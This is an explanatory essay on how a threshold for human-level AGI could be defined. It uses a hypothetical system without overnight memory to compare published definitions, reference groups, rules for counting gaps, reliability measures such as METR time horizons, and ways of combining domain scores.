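# Does an AI system with only a few weaknesses count as human-level AGI?

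## How a threshold for human-level AGI is built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across a broad range of cognitive work. Several AI companies say they are trying to build one, and forecasters try to predict when it will arrive, but nobody has settled exactly what a system must do to qualify. Much of the disagreement is about whether a system can fall short of people in a few areas of ability and still count as AGI.

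Suppose a panel of psychologists divides human cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, perception and memory, and tests an AI system in each. The system meets or exceeds the human standard in nine of them. In the tenth, memory, it cannot retain anything new from one day to the next. It can read a two-hundred-page manual in the morning and work from it expertly all afternoon, but by the next morning it remembers neither the manual nor the work it did. Does this system count as human-level AGI?

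The case is close to reality. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which also divides cognition into ten domains, found that the models of the time were proficient at tasks that depend mainly on knowledge but badly deficient in some more basic abilities, above all long-term memory storage.

### Definitions since 1997

The term first appeared in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. He defined it as systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples include managing a mine and planning a battle. The systems need not be conscious or have any other competence that their application does not strictly require. By this definition, a weakness matters only if it prevents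 the system from doing a job. The forgetful system could probably fly a plane from one airport to another, but it is harder to imagine it running a mine, where it would need to remember yesterday's rockfall.

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) tell this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and quote the definition that Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin gave when the book came out in 2007. The definition includes no human standard. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. "A variety" is a very weak quantifier,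 and nine domains out of ten would surely satisfy it. The wording does not settle whether the forgetful system meets the learning requirement, since that system learns to solve new problems but has to learn again the next day.

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI in 2005. It would replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In the passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, programs would perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's sample of job titles included paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, proofreader, and marriage and family counselor. The forgetful system might make a fine proofreader, but it would be little use as a marriage counselor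 because it would not remember a couple's earlier sessions.

Nilsson's wording varies on how much human work a machine must be able to do. He wrote that human-level machines should be able to do "many" of the things people do, but *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, 2011) quotes another passage from the same article that requires "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". When he imagined colleagues objecting that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, he answered that humans do all of them, although no individual does. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranks the employment test as the hardest of four practical tests for AGI, above making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and earning a university degree. It also calls the test a bit unfair, because probably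 no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs, at least without a lifetime of training.

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets an economic standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, "most" means anything over half, and the charter gives no way to weigh one kind of work against another. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the charter but uses a stricter definition, under which AGI is AI that takes over the vast majority of non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last for months. The forgetful system might qualify under the charter if enough valuable work fits inside a working day, but it would be very unlikely to meet METR's definition because that includes months-long projects.

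In 2023, Legg returned to the question on social media, writing that by AGI he meant better than typical human performance on "virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do". Typical human ability determines both the level of performance required and which tasks count. This excludes diagnosing a rare disease, which people typically cannot do, but includes remembering what one learned yesterday, which nearly everyone can do. Whether the forgetful system qualifies therefore depends on how many exceptions "virtually" allows, which Legg did not quantify in that post.

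The other definitions have the same hole. "Essentially any", "a variety", "most" and "virtually all" each leave room for some weakness without fixing how much. (METR also lists definitions by economic effect, such as a system that generates $100 billion in profits. These avoid the problem, since they contain no list of abilities, but they are no help in deciding whether a given system matches people.)

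### Five choices

To judge a real system by any of these definitions, someone has to choose the domains or tasks, the reference group (the people whose performance sets the standard), the level required in each domain or task, the rule for combining the results, and the test conditions. Most definitions specify one or two of these and leave the rest to the reader.

Whether a weakness counts against a system depends on which tasks the definition includes, as physical work shows. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car, and Nilsson included the work of a dishwasher. Legg's 2023 wording covers only cognitive tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the change in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* She says that common definitions dropped physical tasks as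 it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A system that cannot make coffee therefore fails under the older definitions but not under the newer one, because researchers stopped counting this weakness before they had overcome it.

How finely the list divides cognition also matters. In work at Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, including learning and memory as separate entries. They class the loss of something once learned as a failure of memory, which fits the forgetful system. But in a note on learning they add that robust AI systems should retain new knowledge and skills over time, so a strict examiner might count the same defect under both faculties. The system would then pass eight of the ten faculties instead of nine, even though its abilities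 were the same.

A list drawn from human exams might miss the defect. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that people designed such tests to tell one human being from another, or to check a person's fitness for a task, so the tests leave out the basic features of intelligence that all the candidates share. For example, an exam for paralegals doesn't test whether candidates can remember the previous week.

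**The reference group.** The invented panel used a "human standard", which could mean almost anything. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ so much in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools. It adds that even a fixed human baseline would not help, because humans are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense. The paper concludes that the phrase expresses a sociological comparison and cannot ground a theoretical definition. That may well be right about theory, but a comparison is enough for a practical threshold if everyone knows which people the AI is being compared with. Researchers can make that clear by naming a group and testing a sample of it.

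Definitions of human-level AGI compare AI systems with quite different groups of people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several such definitions. High-level machine intelligence, a term common in surveys of experts, refers to systems that can carry out most professions "at least as well as a typical human". (Presumably this means a typical member of the profession, since the typical human cannot practise most professions.) At the other end is "top human-Expert Dominating AI", which must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In between, *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, and METR's working definition uses an expert.

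To illustrate the effect of this choice, suppose the forgetful system reaches the typical adult's level in nine domains, the educated adult's in eight, the skilled professional's in five and the best human's in one.

| Reference group | Domains at or above the bar | Passes if one gap is allowed? | Passes if more than half is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 9 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Educated adult | 8 of 10 | No | Yes |
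| Skilled professional | 5 of 10 | No | No |
| Best human | 1 of 10 | No | No |

The same machine is human-level in the first row and far below it in the last, but it fails on memory in every row. Comparing it with a more accomplished group adds gaps to its profile, but the memory gap remains even against a less accomplished group, because typical adults remember yesterday about as reliably as professors do.

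Once a comparison group is chosen, the threshold also depends on how high within that group's range a system must score. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the sample's median in all ten faculties, and a much stronger one that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. A system at the 60th percentile in social cognition would meet the median standard for that faculty but fall far short of the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues also mention the best score in the sample as an even stronger test, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

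Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is harder than being average overall, and most people in the sample would not manage it. If the faculties were statistically independent, a person's chance of doing so would be one in 1,024. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, so the true chance is higher, but it must be well under half.

A threshold can also concern reliability, which was the main point of dispute over Legg's 2023 wording. Legg had said that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans would not pass. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, replied in his newsletter that this lowered the basketball rim from ten feet to seven. People are bad at multidigit arithmetic, he wrote, and nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person. But that example shows what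 buyers want from a tool, and if people make mistakes in long multiplication, then human-level multiplication includes some mistakes. Marcus has a stronger argument in his earlier definition, which requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Someone who summarises a film they have just watched does not usually invent scenes. A system that writes a better summary than most people nine times out of ten, but makes up the plot the tenth time, is better than the typical person on average but less reliable.

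Whether a system with one severe weakness passes can depend on how its domain scores are combined. Suppose that 100 marks the bar in every domain, and that the forgetful system scores 120 in nine domains and 0 in memory. It passes if the scores are averaged, since its average is 108, but fails if it must reach 100 in every domain. Burnell and colleagues prefer a profile of scores to a single number, but they apply a strict standard to the word "general". They write that a system that lags behind humans in even one of the ten faculties they list clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. One could question whether this is fair, since people's abilities are uneven too. Adams and colleagues note that it is not unusual for a person's skill in one area to be considerably higher or lower than in another, although a weakness by human standards is still far from a score of zero.

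Test conditions matter too, especially which tools the system can use, because tools can hide a weakness. A system that forgets overnight can recover much of what it lost by writing in a notebook every evening and reading it every morning. Evaluators then have to decide whether the notebook is part of the system. Burnell and colleagues think that evaluators should test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They acknowledge a drawback, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also warn that a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the system can look the events up. At a minimum, they want the people in the comparison to have the same tools.

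A short test can hide the gap even more completely. The forgetful system might score ten out of ten on a one-day exam, but it would fail if it were taught a procedure on Monday and tested on it on Tuesday. Adams and colleagues require an agent to have a "long-term and continual" existence and to support incremental, online learning, which means learning as it goes along. The forgetful system fails these requirements no matter how many domains it does well in.

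Whether a system meets the threshold also depends on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. Burnell and colleagues point out that the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a task, particularly one with many steps. If a system gets a task right half the time and each try is independent, it will pass about 97 per cent of the time when at least one success in five tries is required, but about 3 per cent of the time when all five must succeed.

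### Virtually and solidly human-level

A *virtually* human-level system meets the bar in nearly all domains and falls below it in a few. A *solidly* human-level system meets the bar reliably in every domain, with no gap that determined testers can find. Neither label has an agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) draws a similar contrast in its scale, where a fourth-level agent operates successfully across the majority of human cognitive task domains and a fifth-level agent can carry out the entire suite of human cognitive tasks across all of them. However, a majority could be six domains out of ten, which is much looser than "nearly all". Without its notebook, the forgetful system is virtually human-level when measured against typical adults, but one overnight test is enough to show that it is not solidly human-level.

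## Virtually or solidly human-level: how many gaps a definition allows

The forgetful system is easy to classify because its one gap is obvious. Real AI systems have messier profiles, so classifying them requires exact definitions of both labels.

Suppose that a definition lists n domains and sets a bar in each. A system is virtually human-level if it meets the bar in at least k of them, where k is slightly smaller than n. The forgetful system qualifies if n is ten and k is nine. Whoever writes the definition has to choose k, and "nearly all" gives only rough guidance. It covers nine domains out of ten and doesn't cover six, but seven or eight could go either way. The rule also treats every miss alike. A system that scores 99 for memory when the bar is 100 has one gap, and so does the forgetful system with its score of 0. (An average would tell them apart.)

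A solidly human-level system meets the bar in all n domains and succeeds about as consistently as the people in the reference group. Determined testers fail to find a task that those people can do but the system can't.

Passing in all ten domains is therefore not enough. Any test contains only a small sample of the tasks in each domain, so a system could pass in all ten and still fail at something simple that nobody thought to include.

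### Most tasks, or nearly all of them

*Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems on two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks over which it reaches that performance. A chess engine can be at the top for performance and close to the bottom for generality. The performance scale has five levels above a zero level for ordinary software.

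| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
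| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" best matches many older definitions, including Legg's. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the standard higher than it looks. Anyone who reached the median of skilled adults in Welsh, contract law and organic chemistry would be remarkable, and a Competent AGI has to do something like that across most cognitive tasks.

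The definition gives a system the level that it reaches on most tasks, regardless of how it does on the rest. In 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but were still at the Emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that depended on getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore rated them Emerging overall, and suggested that developers publish the full mix of levels for each model.

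They are stricter about testing. They decline to say what share of a future benchmark a system must pass, but they expect it to be "a very high percentage" and probably not 100, because individual people are generally intelligent even though they don't perform consistently across all possible tasks. However, in the same discussion they write that one can show a system is not an AGI at some level just by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Read literally, this would let a couple of such tasks disqualify a system that passed 99 per cent of the benchmark.

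Those statements are hard to reconcile. If the pass mark is below 100 per cent, the definition must allow some failures. Perhaps they meant to allow only unusual ones, since they also say that the failures nobody has found will eventually be too specialised or atypical to matter in practice. On that reading, the forgetful system probably doesn't qualify, because remembering yesterday is an ordinary ability.

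They also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. Their candidates are metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, which they describe as key prerequisites for generality. If the k-of-n rule included a compulsory domain, a system could meet the bar in nine domains out of ten and still fail because the tenth was compulsory.

A weakness can also lower a system's rating by one level without disqualifying it. DALL-E 2, an image generator, drew better pictures than most people can, so Morris and colleagues rated it Expert as a narrow system. They didn't rate it Exceptional because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and put illegible text in its pictures.

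### Searching for the gap

Shane Legg co-authored that scale, but his own definition allows fewer gaps. In the podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025), he again set the bar at the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, but dropped the word "virtually". He called an AI agent that meets this bar "minimal AGI". He argued that a lower bar would admit systems that fail at things we expect of people, and that a much higher one would require things that many people can't do.

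Legg's test has two stages. The system first attempts a large suite of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which the examiners know how people typically perform. If it fails any of them, it isn't a minimal AGI. If it passes them all, a team gets a month or two to find another cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't, using any method they like, including looking inside the system. If the team finds one, the system fails. Otherwise, Legg would accept it as a minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

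Legg uses "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as inventing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. His minimal AGI sets a lower bar, but neither definition allows any gap that the testers can find, so minimal AGI is not the same as a virtually human-level system.

In an earlier interview, which Patel published as *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg said that no single achievement would convince him, such as beating the video game Minecraft or getting a perfect score on an exam. He would want to know that the system could do lots of different things and "didn't have a gap". One of his examples of something that tests overlooked was episodic memory, which lets a listener remember tomorrow what he was saying in the interview. The forgetful system would therefore fail to meet his standard once somebody tested its episodic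 memory.

Legg admitted to Patel that nobody will ever have a complete set of the things people can do, so a search for gaps might miss one. Suppose that ten testers each try 20 tasks a day for 40 working days, and the system succeeds at all 8,000. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that happening would be (1 − p)^8,000, which drops to about 5 per cent when p is 3/8,000. So if the testers had drawn their tasks at random from everything that people can typically do, they could be 95 per cent confident that the system failed at fewer than about 1 task in 2,700. Real testers instead choose tasks where they expect trouble, which makes a clean result stronger evidence against familiar weaknesses but weaker evidence against those that nobody has imagined.

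The AI researcher François Chollet has a criterion that sounds much the same. In a post that Marcus quotes, he wrote that AGI is reached when it is "no longer easy" to come up with problems that regular people can solve without training but that are infeasible for AI models. Legg replied that he had been saying this inside DeepMind for at least ten years, except that he would limit it to cognitive problems.

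Read literally, Chollet's criterion is looser than Legg's test. A system with a gap that takes a team of specialists six weeks to find could satisfy Chollet and fail Legg, because such a gap is not easy to come up with. Chollet also counts only problems that are infeasible for the AI, which excludes those it solves less often than people do. His criterion therefore falls between the virtual and the solid standard. It requires gaps to be hard to find but doesn't limit their number. In the same exchange, Ben Goertzel asked for a human-like ability to generalise from experience to very different situations, which no count of gaps measures directly.

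### Would a person pass?

Most people fail the solid standard if the bar is the median. If the ten abilities were independent, a person's chance of being above the median in all of them would be 1 in 1,024, but in reality abilities tend to go together. If they are jointly normal (roughly, they follow bell curves with simple correlations between them) and every pair correlates at 0.5, the chance is 1 in 11.

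We can model each score as the sum of two parts, both measured from the average. The general part is the same for all ten of a person's abilities, and the specific part is different for each ability. If the two parts vary equally from person to person, any two scores share half their variation, so their correlation is 0.5. A person is above the median in an ability when the two parts add up to more than zero, which means the specific part is greater than minus the general part.

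Because a bell curve is symmetrical, minus the general part can be treated as an eleventh independent draw from the distribution that produced the ten specific parts. The person clears the bar in all ten abilities if this eleventh draw is the lowest. Each draw is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1 in 11. The person misses the bar in exactly one ability if the eleventh draw is second lowest, which also has a 1 in 11 chance. Therefore, 2 people in 11 meet a definition that allows one miss.

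| Misses allowed out of ten | People who pass if abilities are independent | People who pass if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% (1 in 1,024) | 9% (1 in 11) |
| One | 1.1% | 18% (2 in 11) |
| Two | 5.5% | 27% (3 in 11) |
| Four | 38% | 45% (5 in 11) |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption that simplifies the calculation. Whatever the correlation, at most half of people can meet the solid standard of being above the median in all ten abilities, because half are below the median in any one of them. Even a rule requiring people to be above the median in only six of the ten would exclude more than half of humanity in both columns.

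Legg's standard is easier to meet because it includes only tasks that people can typically do, but generally intelligent people could still fail it. Suppose that 99 people in 100 can do each of a thousand tasks. If their failures were independent, only about 1 person in 23,000 would pass all thousand. Far more would pass in practice, because failures tend to cluster in the same people and a sensible examiner would forgive a slip. But a person with dyslexia, or one who cannot recognise faces, has a lasting gap in something that nearly everybody can do, and nobody concludes that such a person lacks general intelligence.

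One forum writer complained that people who want AGI to do anything any human can do are asking for more than a genius, because no one is world-class at everything. He thought the average person should meet any definition of AGI. He suggested "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" for one that reasons at a human level but may lack things like long-term memory or perception.

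A commenter argued the opposite, that a definition which includes most humans is a bad one. He said that everything interesting humanity does depends on abilities most people lack, and so do the dangers people had been discussing under the name of AGI. The first writer replied that those discussions were really about superintelligence. Another commenter suggested a compromise, which was to compare the system to the median person after a month of training in each task. By that standard, a system would have to play passable chess, even though most people don't know the rules, but it wouldn't have to be a grandmaster.

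The commenter is probably right that rare abilities matter most for AI's effect on the world. Legg himself says that minimal AGI needn't revolutionise anything, since the typical person isn't going to invent the successor to quantum theory. But that is a reason to set a high bar in the domains where rare abilities matter, not to ban gaps. A great physicist can be hopeless with names or unable to draw. Someone who cares about new theories in physics should therefore judge a system by its best domains, rather than by its worst one as the solid standard requires.

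### One weakness or several

A definition that allows "a few" gaps requires counting them, and a finer list of abilities can raise the count. If the list divides memory into memory for facts, events, procedures, faces and plans, the forgetful system has five gaps instead of one. If it also splits the other nine domains into five abilities each, the system fails at 5 out of 50, which is still a tenth. But a memory specialist might divide memory into twelve abilities and leave the other domains whole. The system would then fail at 12 out of 21, more than half the list.

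Grouping abilities together can hide a gap. If memory, knowledge and reasoning share a single score, a system with weak memory may still reach the human-level threshold because it does well enough at the other two.

Finer lists are also harder for people to pass. With ten abilities that correlate at 0.5, 2 people in 11 (18 per cent) pass a rule that allows one miss. With fifty such abilities, 2 in 51 (about 4 per cent) pass the same rule. If the rule instead allows misses on a tenth of the fifty, 6 in 51 (12 per cent) pass. The pass rate therefore changes less with the list when the rule allows a share of misses than when it allows a fixed number, although a share gives no protection against the memory specialist.

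The forum writers ran into this problem when counting jobs. One of them rejected defining AGI as a system that could do more than half of all human jobs, because no person could do that. A commenter replied that he could, with perhaps three weeks of training, since so many people are cashiers, office clerks and assembly-line workers. Someone else pointed out that the answer depends on whether one counts workers or distinct occupations. A few common, easily learned jobs make up a large share of all workers, but in a list of occupations cashier counts no more than neurosurgeon.

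A single entry in a list of abilities can cover both strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents succeeded on their own at an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by type of work, they succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These figures do not compare the agents with people. But if the standard were a 50 per cent success rate, the agents would narrowly fail "AI research" as a single entry. If the three types of work were listed separately, they would comfortably pass one and clearly fail two.

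### Succeeding only some of the time

A system can also fall short without having a gap in the sense used so far, if it can do everything on the list but only some of the time. Marcus had something like this in mind when he proposed calling large language models "broad, shallow intelligence". He wrote that they can attempt a great many kinds of problem, but one never knows whether the answer will be correct or ludicrous.

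METR measures this for software work. It estimates how long skilled professionals take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, and fits a curve that relates the length of a task to an AI agent's chance of completing it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80 per cent horizon as the length at which it predicts success four times in five. The lengths are human working times, and the agents are usually several times faster.

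The horizon is much shorter when more reliability is required. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent reliability but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours.

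METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the task set it used has too few tasks that are hard enough. The problem began with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated 12 hours for that model, but Lee (2026) found in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Taken at face value, the two figures for Mythos Preview fit a simple curve in which the odds of success are 16 hours divided by the length of the task. For a 4-hour task, the odds are four to one, or 80 per cent. The same curve would give 95 per cent for tasks of about 50 minutes and 99 per cent for tasks of just under 10 minutes, but these two figures are extrapolations and could be badly wrong. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could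 spoil the result.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to the excitement about Mythos Preview because the graph behind it covers only software and demands only 50 per cent success, which does not address reliable performance at all. He is right that 50 per cent is a low bar, but an agent that succeeds half the time doesn't necessarily have an even chance at every task. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded at around a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure rate therefore came from tasks it couldn't do, which are ordinary gaps in ability, and only the mixed third showed the unreliability that Marcus was describing.

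These figures also do not show that the agents are less reliable than people, because people fail at long tasks too. METR generally bases its human times on successful attempts alone. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Judging whether an AI that completes four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time meets the human standard requires knowing how often the professionals complete them.

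Reliability is much lower in everyday work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam calculates 80 per cent horizons of about 16 minutes for research work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Some of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Even with a tenfold adjustment, METR's 4 hours might count as 24 minutes at OpenAI, which is still longer than either of Naam's figures.

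METR released new measurements in November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They add much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Most people couldn't design a useful one either, so that failure is a gap only if the models are compared with experts.

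## Combining many abilities into one verdict

Counting a system's gaps treats a near miss the same as a complete failure. Scoring each ability preserves the difference, but two reasonable rules for combining the scores can give the same system very different totals. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) uses about the simplest possible rule. It takes ten domains from the psychology of human intelligence, scores the system out of ten on each, and adds up the results.

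### A map of human abilities

Psychologists who study intelligence give many tests to many people and look at which results go together. For example, people who know a lot of words usually know a lot of facts. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests whose results rise and fall together, and they treat each group as a sign of one underlying ability.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges these abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction or scanning a picture for a detail. The middle layer has the broad abilities, such as visual processing and short-term memory. The top layer is a single general factor, *g*, which reflects that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities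 in a version of the theory by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory to some extent.

The general factor describes a pattern across many people. It doesn't define how general a mind has to be or set a minimum for any single ability, so the theory provides a list of domains but no rule for combining them.

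The list is still useful. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists fixed the domains before anyone tested an AI system on them, so a system can't pass by excelling at a favourable subset. The paper also notes that decades of evidence support the theory, but not the later choices about how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight them.

It is also unclear whether a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a study that ranked language models by their scores on human psychometric tests and then by their behaviour on corresponding tasks. The two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Sexism and racism are attitudes rather than cognitive abilities, so the result may not carry over to a memory test, but that would need to be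 checked.

### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical abilities and senses such as touch, and divides the rest into ten domains, each covering several narrower abilities. A system that earns all 100 points counts as AGI. In long-term memory storage, four points are for remembering associations, such as the name of someone met yesterday, three are for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three are for recalling something exactly, such as a shopping list. Because there is no official data set, anyone can try the tasks on a system and judge whether it solves them, so two graders may give different scores.

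| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 5 or 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **58 or 57** |

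The paper reports two totals for GPT-5, 58 in the abstract and 57 in the discussion, because it scores working memory inconsistently. The summary table gives GPT-5 five points for working memory, but the detailed table gives it four: two for text, none for sound, one for images and one for combining them.

GPT-5 scored about 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. It could recall many facts quickly but still made things up, so it got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations.

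Equal weights have some odd effects. Moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately earns one point, the same as planning, while calculus earns two. The paper uses equal weights to prioritize breadth, but acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable.

These results are from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a score for a later model. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The zero for memory storage may be out of date for some products, since *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) describes memory features as already widely used. A grader would have to decide whether such a feature counts as memory or as one of the workarounds that *A Definition of AGI* says mask a weakness.

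Capping each domain at ten points makes the score stricter than an ordinary average. The forgetful system passed under ordinary averaging because it could score 120 in nine domains and 0 in memory. With the cap, it can earn at most 90 points, so it isn't AGI. A system reaches 100 only if it earns full marks in every domain, so at that threshold the capped average gives the same verdict as the strictest possible rule.

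A total below 100 per cent can be a misleading measure of how close a system is to human-level AGI, because the system may still score zero in one domain. *A Definition of AGI* gives the example of a system that scores 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage, and says that a form of amnesia would severely limit it. The paper therefore recommends reporting the domain scores along with the total.

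A total above 90 guarantees some points in every domain, and a total of 95 guarantees at least half the points in each, since a system can lose only five overall. That is some reassurance about the forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which gives a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. According to the article's summary, the framework also suggests we are "already halfway to AGI". A score of 58 can't support that claim as easily, because the remaining 42 points might be much harder or much easier to get than the first 58.

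### When an average hides a failure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths offset weaknesses too much. An excellent score in mathematics can make up for having no memory, so a system can look general while failing completely at something essential. He wants a score that rewards "coherent sufficiency", meaning competence in every essential domain.

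He draws on psychology and engineering. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, and people who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at the others. In complex machines, the weakest component often limits the whole. However, a correlation between abilities across people doesn't show that each ability needs the others, and an AI system may not have the same dependencies. He also writes that an average assumes, at least implicitly, that the abilities are independent. But an average is a choice about how to weight results, and one can use it while knowing that the abilities are connected.

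The objection to compensation survives these problems. To meet it, Fourati uses the generalized mean, a family of averages that differ in how harshly they treat low scores. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, the generalized mean is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

In other words, raise every score to the power p, average the results, and then undo the power. The lower p is, the more the low scores count:

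- At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean.
- At p = 0 the formula breaks down, because it would divide by zero, but as p gets close to 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. For n scores, this is the nth root of their product.
- At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and takes the reciprocal of the result.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum, which is simply the lowest score.

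For scores of 90 and 10, these four means are 50, 30, 18 and 10.

Fourati plots the generalized mean for every exponent p from −1 to 1 and takes the curve's average height, which he calls the area-under-the-curve score. He thinks the ordinary average is too lenient and the minimum is too insensitive to be practical, since it changes only when the weakest domain improves.

Three systems with the same average show how the rules work. One scores 90 in all ten domains. Another scores 100 in five domains and 80 in the other five. The third, the forgetful system, scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in memory.

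| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Five at 100, five at 80 | 90 | 89.4 | 88.9 | 80 |
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

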